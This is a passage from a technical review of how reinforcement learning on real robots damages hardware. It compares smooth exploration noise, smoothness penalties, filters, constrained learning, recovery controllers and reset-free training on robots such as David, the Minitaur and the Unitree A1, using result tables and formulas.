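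With n = 1, the weights change at every step and the noise is as jerky as before. An older method by Rückstieß and colleagues kept the same weights for a whole episode, which gives very smooth motion but too little variety when episodes are long. With values in between, the noise jumps only once every n steps.

### Smoothness against return

To measure the trade-off, Raffin and colleagues defined a continuity cost:

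C = 100·E[((a_(t+1) − a_t)/Δ_max)²]

where Δ_max is the largest possible change in the command. The cost is 0 for a constant command and 100 for one that jumps between its limits at every step. They trained SAC on four simulated walking and running robots with several kinds of noise, ten times each. Each cell in the table gives the average return of the learned policy, followed by the continuity cost during training.

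| Exploration | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2,562 / 2.6 | 2,600 / 2.0 | 1,661 / 1.8 | 2,216 / 1.8 |
| Independent noise | 2,994 / 4.8 | 3,394 / 5.1 | 2,434 / 3.6 | 2,225 / 3.6 |
| Drifting (OU) noise | 2,692 / 2.9 | 2,849 / 2.3 | 2,200 / 2.1 | 2,089 / 2.0 |
| Noise on the network's weights | 2,834 / 2.9 | 3,294 / 2.1 | 1,685 / 2.2 | 2,294 / 1.8 |
| gSDE, n = 8 | 2,850 / 4.1 | 3,459 / 3.9 | 2,646 / 2.4 | 2,341 / 2.5 |
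| gSDE, n = 64 | 2,970 / 3.5 | 3,160 / 3.5 | 2,476 / 2.0 | 2,324 / 2.3 |
| gSDE, once per episode | 2,741 / 3.1 | 3,044 / 2.6 | 2,503 / 1.8 | 2,267 / 2.2 |

With n = 8, gSDE reduced the continuity cost by 15 to 33 per cent compared with independent noise. Its average return was higher on three robots and about 5 per cent lower on HalfCheetah. Keeping the weights for a whole episode made training even smoother but lowered the return on all four robots compared with n = 8. Drifting noise was smoother than gSDE with n = 8 but always had a lower return.

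Without exploration noise (first row), the continuity cost was still 39 to 54 per cent of its value with independent noise. This suggests that a large part of the jerkiness came from the policy's own commands, as it did with the greedy rule in the simulations of Leo. The percentages don't exactly separate the policy's contribution from that of the noise, because each kind of noise leads to a different policy.

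Raffin and colleagues treat the continuity cost as a proxy for wear, but it is a rough one because it averages the squared changes in the commands and does not include the load on the part. In Meijdam's gear model, torque mattered much more than the number of reversals.

### Results on three real robots

After abandoning independent noise on David, Raffin and colleagues trained the neck in two separate two-hour runs, one with gSDE and one with a low-pass filter that removed command changes faster than about two cycles a second. Both produced working controllers. On a test movement, the gSDE policy had an average position error of 2.65 millimetres and an orientation error of 2.85 degrees. The filtered policy's errors were 1.98 millimetres and 3.53 degrees. An existing controller that engineers had derived from a model of the neck had errors of 1.32 millimetres and 2.90 degrees.

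The filtered policy was the most jittery of the three. Its average change between time steps was 0.38 degrees, compared with 0.20 for gSDE and 0.16 for the model-based controller. This may be because the filter removed most of the bad consequences of jerky commands during training, so training did little to discourage them.

The experiment on David nearly separates the effects of exploration from those of reward, because Raffin and colleagues changed the exploration noise but kept the task the same. Training that had been wearing through the tendons then became practical, so the lack of a reward term for protecting the hardware cannot be the main explanation. The evidence is a single aborted run with no measurement of tendon wear, but the mechanism is simple and did not involve falls.

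The other two robots were a radio-controlled car and a four-legged robot called bert. The car learned to drive round a track in under 30 minutes. Bert learned to walk in about 8 hours of practice on a treadmill, spread over several days. That is many times longer than Leo's gearboxes lasted, but the very soft springs between bert's motors and joints also protected it, along with smooth exploration.

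Raffin's thesis defence slides list two further remedies for wear during exploration, both of which start the robot with a working controller. One computes commands from a learned model of the neck. The other moves bert's legs in smooth, repeating waves, and the learned policy adds corrections. Bert reached 0.14 metres per second when it learned from scratch, 0.26 with well-tuned waves alone, and 0.34 with the same waves plus learning.

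### When the finished policy is still jerky

A policy can send jerky commands even with exploration switched off. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that control the motors of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, so that it turns at the rate the pilot requests. All training took place in simulation, so exploration noise never reached the real motors. But the best policy from an earlier system, Neuroflight, still produced strong, rapid oscillations in flight. Policies from that system could overheat the motors or make the drone impossible to fly.

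Neuroflight's reward included carefully tuned terms for smooth control, but these did not prevent the oscillations on real hardware. Mysore and colleagues suspect that the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator and the complicated reward.

They also found the problem in a much simpler setting, where the policy only had to move a point to a target. The ideal command equals the remaining distance, but the learning algorithms tended to produce policies that pushed nearly as hard as possible in one direction or the other, overshot the target and pushed back. This setting had no complicated machine or sensor noise that could explain the behavior.

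Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026), in *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, attribute jerky commands partly to exploration. Random noise sometimes produces rapid command changes that earn a high reward, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy to reproduce them. The resulting policy overreacts to small changes in its input, which a real robot's sensors produce constantly. If this is right, exploration can still affect a policy after an engineer has switched off the noise, and jitter in a finished policy is not by itself proof of a bad reward.

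### Two penalties on the policy

Mysore and colleagues' method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), penalises jerkiness in the training objective rather than in the reward:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T·L_T − λ_S·L_S

Here J is the algorithm's usual objective, and λ_T and λ_S set the strength of the two penalties. The first compares the commands in successive states:

L_T = ‖π(s_t) − π(s_(t+1))‖

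The second compares the command in a state with the command in a slightly altered copy of it:

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖, with s̄_t drawn from N(s_t, σ)

If a tiny error in the measured rotation changes a motor command by a fifth of its range, L_S is large even if the error never occurs in simulation. The algorithm can calculate directly how each weight in the network affects L_T and L_S, whereas with a reward penalty it has to find smoother behaviour by trial and error.

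The table shows results from real flights. The CAPS figures are averages over ten separately trained policies, and the Neuroflight figures come from that system's best policy. PID is a standard hand-tuned controller.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) | Roughness of the commands (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
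| First penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Second penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The current was 79 per cent lower with CAPS than with Neuroflight, and Mysore and colleagues base their claim of an almost 80 per cent reduction in power consumption on this figure. The tracking error was nearly 80 per cent larger, although they considered the tracking acceptable for flight. In their conclusion, they also claim that the motors heated and wore significantly less. That is plausible at such a low current, but the flight results include no measurements of temperature or wear.

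Part of the saving may be due to the CAPS policies' simpler reward, which combined tracking error and a minimum thrust, rather than to the penalties. A fairer comparison, in simulation, used tracking error as the only reward both with and without CAPS. The CAPS policies tracked about as well with much smaller and smoother motor commands. However, as Raffin and colleagues point out, CAPS does not address exploration noise during training, so it would not have made ordinary noise safe for David.

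### What engineers do now

The most common remedy for walking robots and humanoids trained in simulation is still a reward term for smooth commands, according to Xie and colleagues. In its simplest form, this action-rate penalty is

r_smooth = −w·‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖²

Unlike the action penalty in Gymnasium's *Ant*, a penalty on jerky commands distinguishes a joint that holds a steady torque from one that keeps reversing. But it does not limit steady loads, and DeepMind's soccer robots needed a penalty on torque to do that.

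*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses a positive reward instead. For each joint it is proportional to

exp(−|a_t − a_(t−1)|/σ)

The term gives the full reward when a joint's command stays the same and 5 per cent of it when the command changes by 3σ. Larger changes reduce the reward by almost nothing more, so the term does little to distinguish a hard jolt from a very hard one.

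Xie and colleagues write that engineers keep all such rewards small so that the robot still learns its task, but on difficult tasks the rewards can then become too weak to have an effect. Their alternative directly penalises how strongly each command responds to each input, similar to the second CAPS penalty. They used it to train policies for a physical four-legged robot that hops while swinging its arm.

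Filters are also used, but the evidence on them is mixed. Mysore and colleagues found that adding a filter to a finished policy could cause overshoot, and with one type of filter a total loss of control, because the policy had learned from unfiltered responses. Training with the filter in place is safer in that respect, provided the policy also receives enough recent history, a problem Meijdam had encountered on Leo. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) uses a filter when training a policy to balance a pole on a cart, and describes the filter as critical for protecting the laboratory equipment.

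Adding a filter after training can also work. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) describes a construction loader that learned to rear up and balance. Its training rewarded small and smooth commands, and the policy ran on the real machine without a filter, but the loader behaved better with a low-pass filter like the one Meijdam tried. The filter gave each new command a weight of 0.2, so after a sudden switch from full forward to full reverse, it would take ten steps to deliver 89 per cent of the change.

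A third way to soften commands is to have the policy set target positions for the joints instead of torques. Xie and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement for legged robots: the policy updates its targets about 50 times a second, and a simple controller at each joint works out the torque at least 500 times a second from

τ = K_p·(q_target − q) − K_d·q̇

where q is the joint angle, q̇ is its speed, and K_p and K_d are the gains. The stiffness gain K_p determines how hard a sudden change of target hits the gears. A jump of 0.2 radians adds 20 newton-metres if K_p is 100, but only 4 if it is 20. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports successful policies for every task across at least eight gain settings, from stiff to soft, so low stiffness need not prevent learning. The experimenters did have to rescale the policy's commands for each setting. If an engineer compensates for a softer joint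 with larger jumps in the target, much of the protection disappears.

### The cost of smoothness

Smoother commands also make a robot react more slowly. According to Xie and colleagues, filtering significantly weakens a robot's response to a push and can spoil fast movements. CAPS policies scored somewhat lower on two of Mysore and colleagues' simulated tasks because they took longer to reach the goal.

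Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-WBC*, measured how penalties for effort and abrupt commands affect a full-size humanoid that imitates recorded human movements. In simulation, the standard policy, trained with these penalties, failed on 8.2 per cent of movements in the harder of two test sets. Without them, failures fell to 4.7 per cent, but the average squared change in the commands rose from 0.54 to 1.46. The team considered the resulting policy too jittery for a real robot. Part of the improvement may have come from stronger rather than faster movements, because the effort penalties were also removed.

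They also tested a refinement of CAPS called Grad-CAPS, which penalises changes in the direction and speed of a command rather than every change. Commands of 0, 1, 2, 3 and commands of 0, 1, 0, 1 have equally large steps, so the first CAPS penalty treats them alike. Grad-CAPS penalises only the zigzag, which also reverses a gear or drags a tendon back and forth. With this penalty in place of the reward terms, the humanoid's commands were almost as smooth as the standard policy's, at 0.56, and it failed on 6.6 per cent of the movements. The improvement was a little under half of what Jiang and colleagues had obtained by removing the penalties altogether.

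## Falls and recovery controllers on Google's walking robots

Smooth commands protect the motors and gears, but a robot that moves smoothly can still fall. Between 2018 and 2022, Google researchers and their university partners trained four-legged robots on real hardware in three experiments, each of which handled falls differently. None of the three papers lists broken parts, so this section uses the number of falls as a proxy for damage.

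### The Minitaur and the people who reset it

Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Minitaur to walk on a flat floor in about two hours, with no practice in simulation. The Minitaur is a four-legged robot that weighs about 7 kilograms. Its eight motors drive the legs directly, so it has no gear teeth for torque reversals to wear out. The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic, which Raffin and colleagues later used on David's neck. The reward at each step was

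r = (x_t − x_(t−1)) − 0.05·|ä_t| − 0.5·|φ_t| − Σ max(−0.3 − q_i, 0)

The first term is the distance the robot moved forward. The second penalises joint acceleration ä, and the third penalises the body's sideways roll φ. The last is a penalty that applies when either front leg, at angle q_i, folds under the robot. Haarnoja and colleagues found the last two penalties necessary because the robot commonly failed by rolling over or folding its front legs.

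So this reward did account for the robot's condition, and its penalties were large compared with the reward for progress. At the final walking speed of 0.32 metres per second, the robot received 0.0064 per step for progress. If the formula uses metres and radians, a roll of 6 degrees subtracted about 0.05, eight times as much.

The robot still fell, and someone had to put it back each time it fell or ran out of floor. Haarnoja and colleagues report about 400 attempts of up to 10 seconds each, but don't count falls or resets. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) later put the number of resets at over a hundred in one passage and at hundreds in another. Many of these may have been needed because the robot ran out of floor, not because it fell, since a full attempt at the final speed covers more than 3 metres. The 160,000 commands in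 the two-hour training run add up to only 53 minutes of movement, so the robot spent more than half of that time not walking.

Rewarding a robot for distance may encourage falls. In simulation, a robot can settle on "diving forward", which gains some distance before it hits the ground. Haarnoja and colleagues say their algorithm escaped this habit because it kept the commands random for longer. The randomness apparently helped the robot find a gait that did not end in a fall, although it had put the tendons on David at risk.

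At the end of the paper, the team named two remaining problems. The robot depended heavily on people to reset it, and it had no safety layer, which a larger robot would need.

### Walking back and forth

Ha and colleagues addressed the resets first. They trained a separate policy for each direction of travel, and a simple scheduler chose the direction towards the centre of the work area at the start of each attempt. If the centre was behind the robot, it practised walking backward. The Open Ant's reward later used a similar idea. Even a poor policy usually moved the Minitaur slightly the right way, and after 10 to 20 attempts the robot was covering at least a centimetre.

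The software ended an attempt early when the robot neared the edge. The algorithm then added an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, so that stopping at the edge did not penalize the policy as a fall would.

The reward for each direction was

r = u·(x_t − x_(t−1)) + w·(θ_t − θ_(t−1)) − 0.001·|ä_t|²

where x is now the robot's position on the floor, u is the direction it should walk in, θ is its heading, and w is zero except when the robot is learning to turn. The penalty on acceleration remained, but the penalty on roll was gone. A separate constraint on the body's tilt replaced it.

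Two other protections were separate from the reward. A low-pass filter removed command changes faster than about 5 cycles a second to reduce motor wear from jerky exploration. A hand-written controller stood the robot up after a fall. Standing up took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole attempt. Ha and colleagues hoped to replace this controller with a learned one.

On a flat area of 5 by 2 metres, the Minitaur learned to walk forward and backward in 1.5 hours. Two of the three training runs needed no human intervention. In the third, people had to free the robot from a corner twice. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats, with 20 to 30 manual resets, which Ha and colleagues attribute largely to the smaller work areas.

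The robot could stand up by itself, so it may have fallen even in runs without human intervention. Ha and colleagues do not report how many times the real robot fell. In simulation, the scheduler cut the number of times the robot left its area to 5–10 per cent of the usual figure. Much of the reduction in human effort therefore probably came from the scheduler and the stand-up controller, neither of which prevents falls.

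### Raising the price of a fall

The constraint on tilt was the part meant to prevent falls. In general, a constrained learning problem has the form

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return of policy π, J_C is its expected cost, and d is the highest cost the engineer will accept. The cost could be 1 for each fall, for example. Most learning algorithms can only maximise a single number, so the usual method combines the two with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

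L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. While the cost is above the limit, the price rises. When the cost is below the limit, the price falls again, but never below zero.

Suppose a robot has two gaits. The fast one earns a return of 10 and leads to 0.5 falls per attempt, while the careful one earns 8 and leads to 0.05. The limit is 0.1 falls per attempt, η is 1, and λ starts at zero. At first the fast gait is better, so each update raises λ by 0.4. The careful gait becomes better once 8 − 0.05·λ exceeds 10 − 0.5·λ, which happens when λ passes 4.44. That takes twelve updates, during which the robot falls in half of its attempts. λ then drops by 0.05 per update, and after eight updates the fast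 gait is better again for one update. This cycle of one update with the fast gait and eight with the careful one averages exactly 0.1 falls per attempt.

The example shows two weaknesses of the method. The penalty weight rises only after the robot exceeds the limit, so the constraint does little to prevent the earliest falls. The limit also holds only on average. During training, such a constraint works as an integrity term with a self-adjusting weight, and it cannot block a dangerous command.

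Ha and colleagues constrained tilt rather than falls. They defined a safety margin

f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

and required its expected value to be at least zero. A level robot has a margin of 15 degrees, and one that has pitched onto its nose at 90 degrees has a margin of −75. If the algorithm averages over all steps, five level steps make up for one on the nose. A fall also ends the attempt, so it contributes few bad steps to the average.

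In simulation, the robot learned to walk with about 40 falls under the constraint, compared with over 100 when neither the reward nor a constraint covered tilt. A missing term for tilt could therefore explain more than half of the falls in this experiment, but not the other 40 or so. An ordinary penalty with a fixed weight of 1 did even better than the constraint, while a weight of 100 spoiled the walking. Finding a good weight requires many training runs, during which a real robot would fall many times. The multiplier makes this search unnecessary.

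### A second controller that takes over

The third experiment used a recovery controller to prevent falls during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a 12.7-kilogram Unitree A1. Their learning policy, the "learner", set features of the gait, such as stepping frequency and foot placement, and a conventional controller calculated the motor torques 250 times a second. Even an untrained learner therefore produced something like a gait.

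The recovery controller takes over when the robot enters a "safety trigger set", a range of states from which it is close to falling but can still recover. For the A1, these were states in which

- the body was lower than 20 centimetres or higher than 30
- it pitched or rolled by more than about 15 degrees
- it moved sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second
- it rolled faster than about 29 degrees per second.

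Giving control back is harder. If the learner resumed as soon as the robot left the trigger set, it might push the robot straight back in, and control would keep switching. So before a handover, a dynamics model predicts what would happen if the learner were in charge. The model treats the robot as a single rigid body pushed along by its feet, and it predicts the body's position, orientation and speeds from

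s′ = A·s + B·a

where s is the present state, a is the learner's command and s′ is the state one step later. The software repeats this for w steps of 0.016 seconds. If none of the predicted states is in the trigger set, the learner gets control back. Otherwise the recovery controller continues. The prediction is used only for handing back control, so the learner remains free to explore near the edge of the trigger set.

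Yang and colleagues tested different look-ahead times in simulation, with a heavier robot that was learning a "catwalk", in which the left and right feet land close together:

| Look-ahead (seconds) | Falls | Uses of the recovery controller | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 551 ± 84 | 106,280 | 1,517 ± 282 |
| 0.08 | 548 ± 87 | 104,532 | 1,677 ± 32 |
| 0.16 | 335 ± 34 | 116,155 | 1,575 ± 275 |
| 0.24 | 299 ± 86 | 157,285 | 1,506 ± 229 |
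| 0.32 | 204 ± 20 | 194,198 | 1,433 ± 307 |

Looking a third of a second ahead prevented more than 60 per cent of the falls, with little clear loss of reward. Widening the trigger set was a worse trade-off. The strictest version reduced falls from 335 to 275, but the reward fell by more than half because the recovery controller kept interrupting the learner.

The real A1 did not use the look-ahead because it took too long to compute. Instead, the recovery controller kept control for one second each time it took over. It was a conventional controller tuned in simulation, which worked better on the real robot than a learned one. The hardware results are therefore evidence for the trigger set and the recovery controller, but not for the dynamics model's predictions.

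### Falls on the real A1

The robot learned three tasks. The learner lost 1 point for each step that the recovery controller was active, which encouraged it to avoid the states that triggered the controller.

| Task | What the reward favoured | Training (minutes) | Falls | Steps under the recovery controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | Low energy use | 45 | 0 | 20%, falling to nearly 0% |
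| Catwalk | Feet close together | 29 | 0 | 6.8% at the first update |
| Two-leg balance | Body height of 45 centimetres | 28 | 4 | 82.5%, falling to 67.5% |

The times add up to 102 minutes, but the paper's abstract gives 115. The paper reports fewer than five falls in two-leg balance, and Yang gives the exact number. During the first two tasks, the robot walked back to its starting position by itself, so nobody had to reset it. It learned a gait that used 34 per cent less energy than its normal trot, and a catwalk with the feet about 41 per cent closer together than normal.

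The result for two-leg balance is less impressive than it looks, because the policy had already trained in simulation and the recovery controller was controlling the robot most of the time. The learner controlled between 17.5 and 32.5 per cent of the steps, or roughly 5 to 9 of the 28 minutes.

The recovery controller seems to have been the main reason for the low number of falls on the other two tasks. The conventional controller underneath the learner also kept the gait sensible, but the methods that Yang and colleagues wanted to compare theirs with had it too, and most of them could not complete even ten attempts on the real robot without a fall. Recovery RL, an earlier method that switches to its recovery controller when a neural network predicts danger, did avoid falls at the start of the catwalk task. However, its recovery controller was active on 75.6 per cent of the steps, so the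 learner had little chance to practise.

The hardware evidence suggests that the main cause of falls was early exploration rather than a badly designed reward. The most effective change was to take control away from the learner in dangerous states. The penalty for triggering a recovery could have helped only later in training.

### What the learner sees

A recovery controller changes the data that the robot learns from. Suppose the robot is tipping over and the learner outputs a lunge, but the recovery controller overrides it with a wide step that prevents the fall. If the algorithm records the wide step as the learner's output, its calculation is wrong, because it assumes that the recorded commands came from the learner with known probabilities.

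Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, a study carried out entirely in simulation, derive a correction for algorithms that learn from the current policy's own data. Such algorithms adjust the policy's weights θ according to how each weight affects the probability of a whole attempt. That probability is a product with one factor for each command and one for the robot's response to it. The factors for the recovery controller's commands do not depend on θ, so they drop out when the product is differentiated:

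∇J_mix = E[(Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t))·return], summed only over steps where the learner was in control

Here J_mix is the return from the actions of the learner and the recovery controller together. The algorithm ignores the recovery controller's actions but still counts their consequences in the return.

Yang and colleagues had instead recorded the lunge, the command that the learner proposed but the robot never carried out. Daneshmand and colleagues treat this as a source of bias too, but the argument is weaker here because what happens next doesn't depend on a proposal that the robot ignores. Over many random proposals, the undeserved credit and blame should cancel out, leaving extra noise in the learning signal rather than a consistent error.

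A correct calculation still leaves another problem, which is that the learner improves the performance of the pair and not its own. It may never learn to cope with states that the recovery controller always handles. Daneshmand and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between the two returns:

|J − J_mix| ≤ 2·r_max·β / (1 − γ)²

where J is the learner's return on its own, r_max is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and β is the share of time, weighted by the discount, that the learner would spend outside the safe region if left alone. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if β is below 1 per cent. Their simulated robot dog still relied on the recovery controller for about 5 per cent of the time at the end of training, and they recommend keeping the controller as a permanent fallback.

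### When the recovery controller is weak

A recovery controller has to work before training starts. Yang and colleagues adjusted their trigger set by running a random policy on the real A1 until the recovery controller could prevent it from falling, though they acknowledge that the controller still failed occasionally. Switching between controllers can also contribute to falls. In simulation, the robot fell in 9.5 per cent of attempts at a pacing gait, compared with 2.5 per cent on the catwalk, partly because the recovery controller used a different gait and the sudden change made the robot wobble.

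Daneshmand and colleagues measured the effect of less reliable recovery by training three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a version of Ant, and a Unitree Go1 robot dog. In spot checks, the recovery controllers succeeded 97 to 100 per cent of the time on HalfCheetah and the Go1, but only 70 to 91 per cent on Ant. The table gives the average number of falls over ten training runs. PPO is a standard learning algorithm, used here without protection against falls. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian use a constraint on falls instead of a recovery controller, and PPO-Lagrangian enforces it with a multiplier.

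| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| Yang and colleagues' method, adapted | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

On Ant, both of the older recovery methods led to more falls than PPO with no protection. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle in which the learner keeps entering dangerous states, the recovery controller keeps failing there, and the learner never learns to avoid them. The comparison only partly tests Yang and colleagues' method, because the adapted version leaves out their dynamics model and uses a different recovery controller.

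SafeExplorer avoids this partly by having the learner imitate only the recovery controller's successful recoveries. All ten of its runs on Ant reached the target performance, while variants without this rule reached it in at most two of ten.

With an even weaker recovery controller, SafeExplorer also failed. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, recovery controllers below a certain standard led to about three times as many falls as PPO, and the robot did not learn its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery controller prevents a fall before using it in training. Other researchers accept that some falls will happen and train robots to land with less damage.

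The constraints were unreliable too. They worked well on HalfCheetah, where staying upright is easy. On the Go1, however, CPO averaged 0.96 falls per attempt against a limit of 0.05, more than twice as many as PPO, which had no limit. PPO-Lagrangian reduced falls on the Go1 by only about a quarter.

SafeExplorer's figures leave out the falls that occurred while its recovery controllers were being trained, which numbered 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on the Go1. Including them shrinks the reduction relative to PPO from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on the Go1. These falls would do no harm if the training took place in simulation, as long as the resulting controller also worked on the real robot. But the Go1's remaining 830 falls would still be a lot for a physical machine. They occurred over the equivalent of 44 hours of movement, or about 19 falls an hour, while the real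 A1 fell four times in 102 minutes. The A1 had an easier problem, because its learner only adjusted a gait that a conventional controller could already produce.

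## A robot dog that learns to walk without being picked up

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the Unitree A1 rarely fell because a conventional controller produced its steps and a recovery controller took over when it tipped. A policy that sets every joint angle without either controller makes the robot fall often. In three experiments led from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021 and 2022, the A1 got up by itself and carried on practising. This method, called reset-free learning, saves a lot of labour but doesn't reduce the impact of the falls.

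### How much work resets take

Suppose a robot falls f times per hour of movement and each reset takes t seconds. Someone also has to wait nearby between falls, so an hour of practice takes up

H = 1 + f·t/3600

hours of that person's time. Ha and colleagues put the Minitaur's resets at over a hundred in a session with 53 minutes of movement. Not all of them followed falls, but f = 100 is a reasonable guess for a beginner. For t, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, estimate that each fall costs a small robot dog an extra 5 to 10 seconds. With t = 10, H is about 1.28, which means an hour of waiting and 17 minutes of lifting.

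An hour of this supervision is manageable, but Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) point out in *A Walk in the Park* that another team's A1 controller needed the equivalent of 4.5 months of simulated experience. At the same fall rate, a real robot would fall about 330,000 times in that period and need about 4,200 hours of supervision, or more than two years of full-time work. The true figures would be lower because robots fall less often as they improve. But even a robot that never fell would need about 3,300 hours of supervision if someone had to stay with it.

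An hour of practice takes 77 minutes, and halving the number of falls would cut that by only 8 minutes. A robot that gets up unaided could free the person for all 77 minutes even if it fell just as often. A large drop in human effort is therefore poor evidence that damage has dropped.

### A six-legged forerunner

Reset-free learning was used earlier for robots that were already broken. If a robot loses a leg inside a collapsed building, nobody can carry it back to a starting line after every attempt. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) presented a method for this case and tested it on a deliberately damaged six-legged robot.

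The robot chose from a repertoire of movements the team had prepared in a simulation of the intact machine. After each attempt, which lasted a few seconds, a statistical model corrected its prediction of where that movement would take the damaged robot. A planner then picked the next movement to make from wherever the robot stood. The reward was positive for reaching a target, negative for hitting an obstacle and zero otherwise. Without human help, the real robot regained most of its ability to walk.

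Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues warn that too many trials may damage such a robot further, but their reward has no term for damage. Their method protected the robot by needing few trials. The repertoire probably helped too, because it excluded most of the wild movements an untrained policy would try.

### Standing up as a separate skill

In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) gave the A1 a learned stand-up policy instead of a hand-written controller like the Minitaur's. They trained the policy in simulation by dropping the robot from about half a metre with its body rolled by up to 135 degrees. The robot earned a reward for turning right side up and, once upright, for matching a standing pose.

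The resulting policy makes the robot roll over and jump to its feet. It succeeded every time in the real experiments, while the manufacturer's routine was slower and less reliable on memory foam.

The walking policies also began in simulation and then continued to learn on the real robot. Their reward scored how closely the A1 imitated a reference movement, either a dog's pacing gait from motion capture or an animator's sidestep:

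r = 0.5·r_pose + 0.05·r_speed + 0.2·r_feet + 0.15·r_body + 0.1·r_travel

The five terms measure the match in joint angles, joint speeds, foot positions, body position and body velocity. The first is

r_pose = exp(−5·Σ(q̂_j − q_j)²)

where q̂_j is the reference angle of joint j and q_j is the actual one. If all 12 joints are 0.2 radians off, or about 11 degrees, r_pose drops to 0.09, so the reward strongly favours staying close to the reference. It has no term for torque or impact, though, and joint speeds count for only 5 per cent. Jerky movement around the right pose loses little. A low-pass filter on the joint targets provided the smoothing instead.

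At first, the robot tended to twitch violently and fall when sidestepping on real carpet, doormats and memory foam, and it tripped when walking backward on a lawn. The likely cause was a mismatch between simulation and reality. On carpet, for example, the robot's rubber feet deformed in ways the simulator did not reproduce. After less than 2 hours of training on the lawn and less than 2.5 hours on each indoor surface, the robot walked and sidestepped reliably. The algorithm and reward were unchanged, so the falls stopped without a new reward term for physical integrity.

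A person still carried the robot back when it drifted out of its area. This happened less often when the robot alternated between practising forward and backward walking, as the Minitaur had. The training times include time spent swapping batteries and "handling robot malfunctions", which the paper does not describe further.

### Walking from scratch in 20 minutes

*A Walk in the Park* did without simulated practice in walking. The A1 began with an untrained network and reused the earlier stand-up policy. In four runs on foam mats, it learned to walk in about 17 minutes of movement, or 20 minutes including interruptions. It needed about as long on a mattress, bark mulch, grass and a hiking trail. The reward was

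r = r_v − 0.1·ω²

where ω is the speed at which the robot turns. The term r_v is 1 when the forward speed is between one and two times the target, and smaller outside that range. A robot that stands still receives 0.5.

This reward has no integrity term, but it could still penalise falls heavily, because tilting by more than 30 degrees ended the episode and the robot earned no further reward. If the discount factor is 0.99, a robot that would otherwise have stood still forever, earning 0.5 per step, loses a return of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 when it falls.

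An early version of the reward caused falls. It measured speed along the robot's own body, so falling counted as moving forward when the nose pointed at the floor, and the A1 dove onto its head. Smith and colleagues fixed this by measuring speed parallel to the ground, without adding a penalty for stress on the body.

Limits on joint motion provided more protection. The policy could move the target angle of each leg's sideways hip joint only 11 degrees to either side of a default pose, and those of the other two joints 23 degrees. The limits mattered most in the first minute, when the robot picked targets at random from the permitted range. They also helped with learning, since the robot made no progress in simulation without them.

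Early tests on the real robot also led the team to choose a deeper crouch as the default pose, because it resulted in fewer failures. The crouch reduced impacts but put a higher steady load on the knees. It increases the tilt of the lower leg from about 40 to 52 degrees, which raises the load by about 22 per cent according to the formula for a standing robot's knee torque.

The robot wore a protective shell, and the mats cushioned its falls on the hard floor. The paper's learning curves show walking speed rather than falls, but its description of training suggests when falls were likely. At first, the robot mostly shuffled. After 10 minutes it took large steps but could not keep its balance, and after 15 it moved more cautiously. The middle of training may have been the most dangerous stage, because the robot was moving fast before it had learned to stay upright.

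### Starting on its back

In *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), the A1 started on its back and had to learn to roll over, stand and walk with a single policy. The algorithm, Dreamer, trains a network called a world model to predict what the robot will sense and what reward it will receive after each command. The policy then practises on these predictions, 16 steps at a time. Once the model is reasonably accurate, the policy makes many of its bad attempts in the computer rather than on the robot.

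The reward had five terms, and each counted only while the ones before it were at least 70 per cent satisfied:

1. the body is the right way up
2. the hip joints match a standing pose
3. the shoulder joints match it
4. the knee joints match it
5. the robot moves forward, with full reward at 0.3 metres per second.

At each step, a robot on its back received almost no reward, one standing nearly still got 9 points, and one walking at full speed got the maximum of 14. Most of the reward therefore depended on being upright. No reward term covered torque, jerky commands or impacts, but a filter removed fast command changes to protect the motors.

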